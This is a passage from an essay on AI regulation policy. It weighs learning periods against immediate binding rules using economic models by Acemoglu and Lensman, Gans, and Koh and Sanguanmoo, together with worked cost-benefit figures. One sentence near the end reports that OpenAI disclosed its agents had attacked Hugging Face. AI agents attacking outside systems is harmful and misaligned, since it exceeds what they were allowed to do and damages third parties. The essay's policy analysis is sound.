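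The cost of a needless rule varies even more. Suppose a licensing system wasted an amount equal to 1% of the $10.3 trillion that the industry is projected to spend on infrastructure by 2032, or about $100 billion. If *p* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.3, waiting a year is worthwhile as long as a year of danger would cost less than about $270 billion. For a reporting duty that cost all developers together $50 million, the break-even point would be $135 million, far below the $1 billion at which the state laws treat an incident as a catastrophe. The inputs are guesses, but the two results are so far apart that better guesses are unlikely to close the gap.

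### Does learning need time or use?

The model treats *q* as a fixed number, but how people learn affects the answer. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns simply as time passes. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may cause a disaster at some unknown time, and some of the sectors that have switched by then can't switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming.

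"Regulating Transformative Technologies" (Acemoglu and Lensman) finds that society should adopt the technology gradually, slowly at first and faster later, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. In its numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors that have switched can't go back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

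In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly if the damage it could do is large. They assume that this damage grows with the technology's abilities, so faster improvement increases the possible harm. It also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of them. In sectors where the damage from a disaster would be smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it sooner.

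The dates in the example are unrealistic for planning. Because the two technologies start out equally good, no sector switches technologies under the formula for about the first 18 years in the slower-growth case. By contrast, ChatGPT reached 100 million users two months after its launch. Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution about conclusions that depend so much on assumptions. But their example shows that a short wait may provide little information, since after three years without a disaster, the estimated chance of one would have fallen only from 20% to about 18%.

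Acemoglu and Lensman also propose what they call a regulatory sandbox. Sectors with low potential damage could use the technology freely, while other sectors could not use it until a set date. This is nearly the reverse of a learning period, because the restrictions come first and loosen later. They also acknowledge that if regulation can prevent misuse, faster adoption may become the best policy, so good rules could speed it up.

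Gans replied that some harms appear only when people use a technology, so a slow rollout also slows learning. This is the best economic argument for letting AI spread quickly. Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but does damage of 5 per period if it is dangerous, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If nobody can learn anything, the technology is worth using only if the chance of danger is below 20%. If full use in the first period reveals the danger and people can then stop, it is worth trying up to a chance of about 32%. If people can't stop, full use from the beginning makes sense only below about 12%.

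This argument supports quick release, but it depends on Gans's assumption that, in the reversible case, the regulator will cut back use once it sees harm. A ban on new rules would take away the regulator's power to do this while the ban lasted, except where existing law already provided it.

Each account of learning is right about some AI risks. Unreliable advice and the effects of chatbots on schoolwork depend on how people behave, which laboratory tests predict poorly. Mistakes of this kind are also fairly easy to correct. But experts can test whether a model helps with biological weapons before the public uses it. So the learning that matters most for frontier safety rules doesn't require leaving the public unprotected.

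### A cap that moves with the regulator's knowledge

In practice developers know more than regulators, but Acemoglu and Lensman's model leaves this out. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) build their model around this difference in knowledge in *Robust Technology Regulation*. In their model, a developer advances a technology and may privately learn whether it is safe. The developer always wants to go further than the regulator would, perhaps because other people bear part of the harm. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, if anything, so it looks for the policy with the best worst-case result.

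Under the best policy, the developer pays a fixed fee and can then develop the technology without further charge up to a set level, but not beyond it. Nothing distorts its decisions below that cap, so it can stop as soon as it gets bad news. The developer is keener than society to continue, so if it wants to stop, society does too.

The cap guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, which is enough confidence for the developer to continue but not enough for the regulator. Adding numbers to one of their examples shows the problem. Suppose each unit of development gives both the developer and society a benefit of 1 if the technology is safe and a loss of 1 if it is harmful. In the harmful case, society also loses a tenth of the square of the number of units. A developer that is 60% sure of safety will keep going indefinitely. At the same odds, society's total expected benefit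 peaks at 2.5 units and becomes a loss after five.

A steady tax on development would not reliably prevent this. In the worst case, the developer sees just enough reassurance at each stage to make the tax worth paying, and the public's loss can be unlimited. Koh and Sanguanmoo think this pattern is natural for technologies with rare but extreme dangers, because confidence grows each time nothing goes wrong. They find that penalties after harm occurs reduce the problem but don't remove it, because a company can't pay more than it has.

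If the regulator is also learning, it should adjust the cap, but only as its own beliefs change. A developer's confidence isn't enough to justify raising it. An agency with few experts would change its mind slowly and hold back useful technology, so developers have an interest in a competent regulator.

Koh and Sanguanmoo sometimes call the cap a deadline, which can be confused with a sunset date, when a learning period ends and regulators may impose binding rules. Their deadline is a level of development, such as the amount of computation in a training run, at which the developer must stop. A law modeled on their result would set a limit on the first day and relax it as officials learned more.

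There are serious practical obstacles. The model has only one developer, so it can't show what happens if a cap in one country moves the work to another. The regulator must measure the level of development, and computation is an imperfect measure because developers keep getting more capability from less of it. The regulator also needs a reasonable starting estimate of the danger, which people disagree about. Planning for the worst case also gives up some benefits in the more likely cases.

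Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, extend the analysis to learning from both use and time. The best policy then limits how far the technology may advance in each period and adjusts that limit as new information arrives. They prove that this is the only policy of its kind that a regulator would still want to follow later, whatever has happened. This result is relevant to the repeated extensions of the spaceflight bar. When a date fixed years earlier arrives, legislators may have a sound reason to move it, and the public can't easily tell whether they moved it for that reason or because of lobbying. A limit that already responds to evidence gives legislators less reason to rewrite it. But the proof assumes a regulator that wants what society wants, so it doesn't cover a captured one.

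Neither author advocates stopping AI. In the 2026 paper they describe the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the largest models as premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from continued scaling. That version is dated June 2, 2026, about seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

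### Which numbers are in dispute

Supporters of a learning period mostly argue about *C*. They expect needless rules to be expensive, especially for small firms, and hard to repeal. They also think existing law keeps *D* low. They say much less about *q*, although their case depends on it. The main US proposals do little to raise it because they require little or no reporting.

Supporters of immediate binding rules think *D* is very large, partly permanent and growing. They also expect *q* to stay low while developers control the evidence, and the wait to be renewed when it ends. A large enough *D* can outweigh everything else. If *D* is 1,000 instead of 50, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is below about 2%, even if the year is certain to reveal whether the danger is real.

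Supporters of reporting first assume that lawmakers can change *q*. Suppose a reporting duty raised it from 0.1 to 0.4. The expected loss from waiting a year before adopting a detailed rule would fall from 21.2 to 15.8, below the 18 expected from adopting the rule at once. Waiting would then be the better choice, provided that reporting itself added less than 2.2 to the expected loss.

Much of the public argument is about *p*, the chance that the technology is dangerous, and many people refuse to estimate it. They only need to judge whether *p* is above or below a threshold. If *C* is 20, *D* is 50 and *q* is 0.3, waiting a year is worthwhile when *p* is below about 11%. If *D* is 1,000, the threshold drops to about 0.6%, and few people could honestly claim to know that the risk is lower than that.
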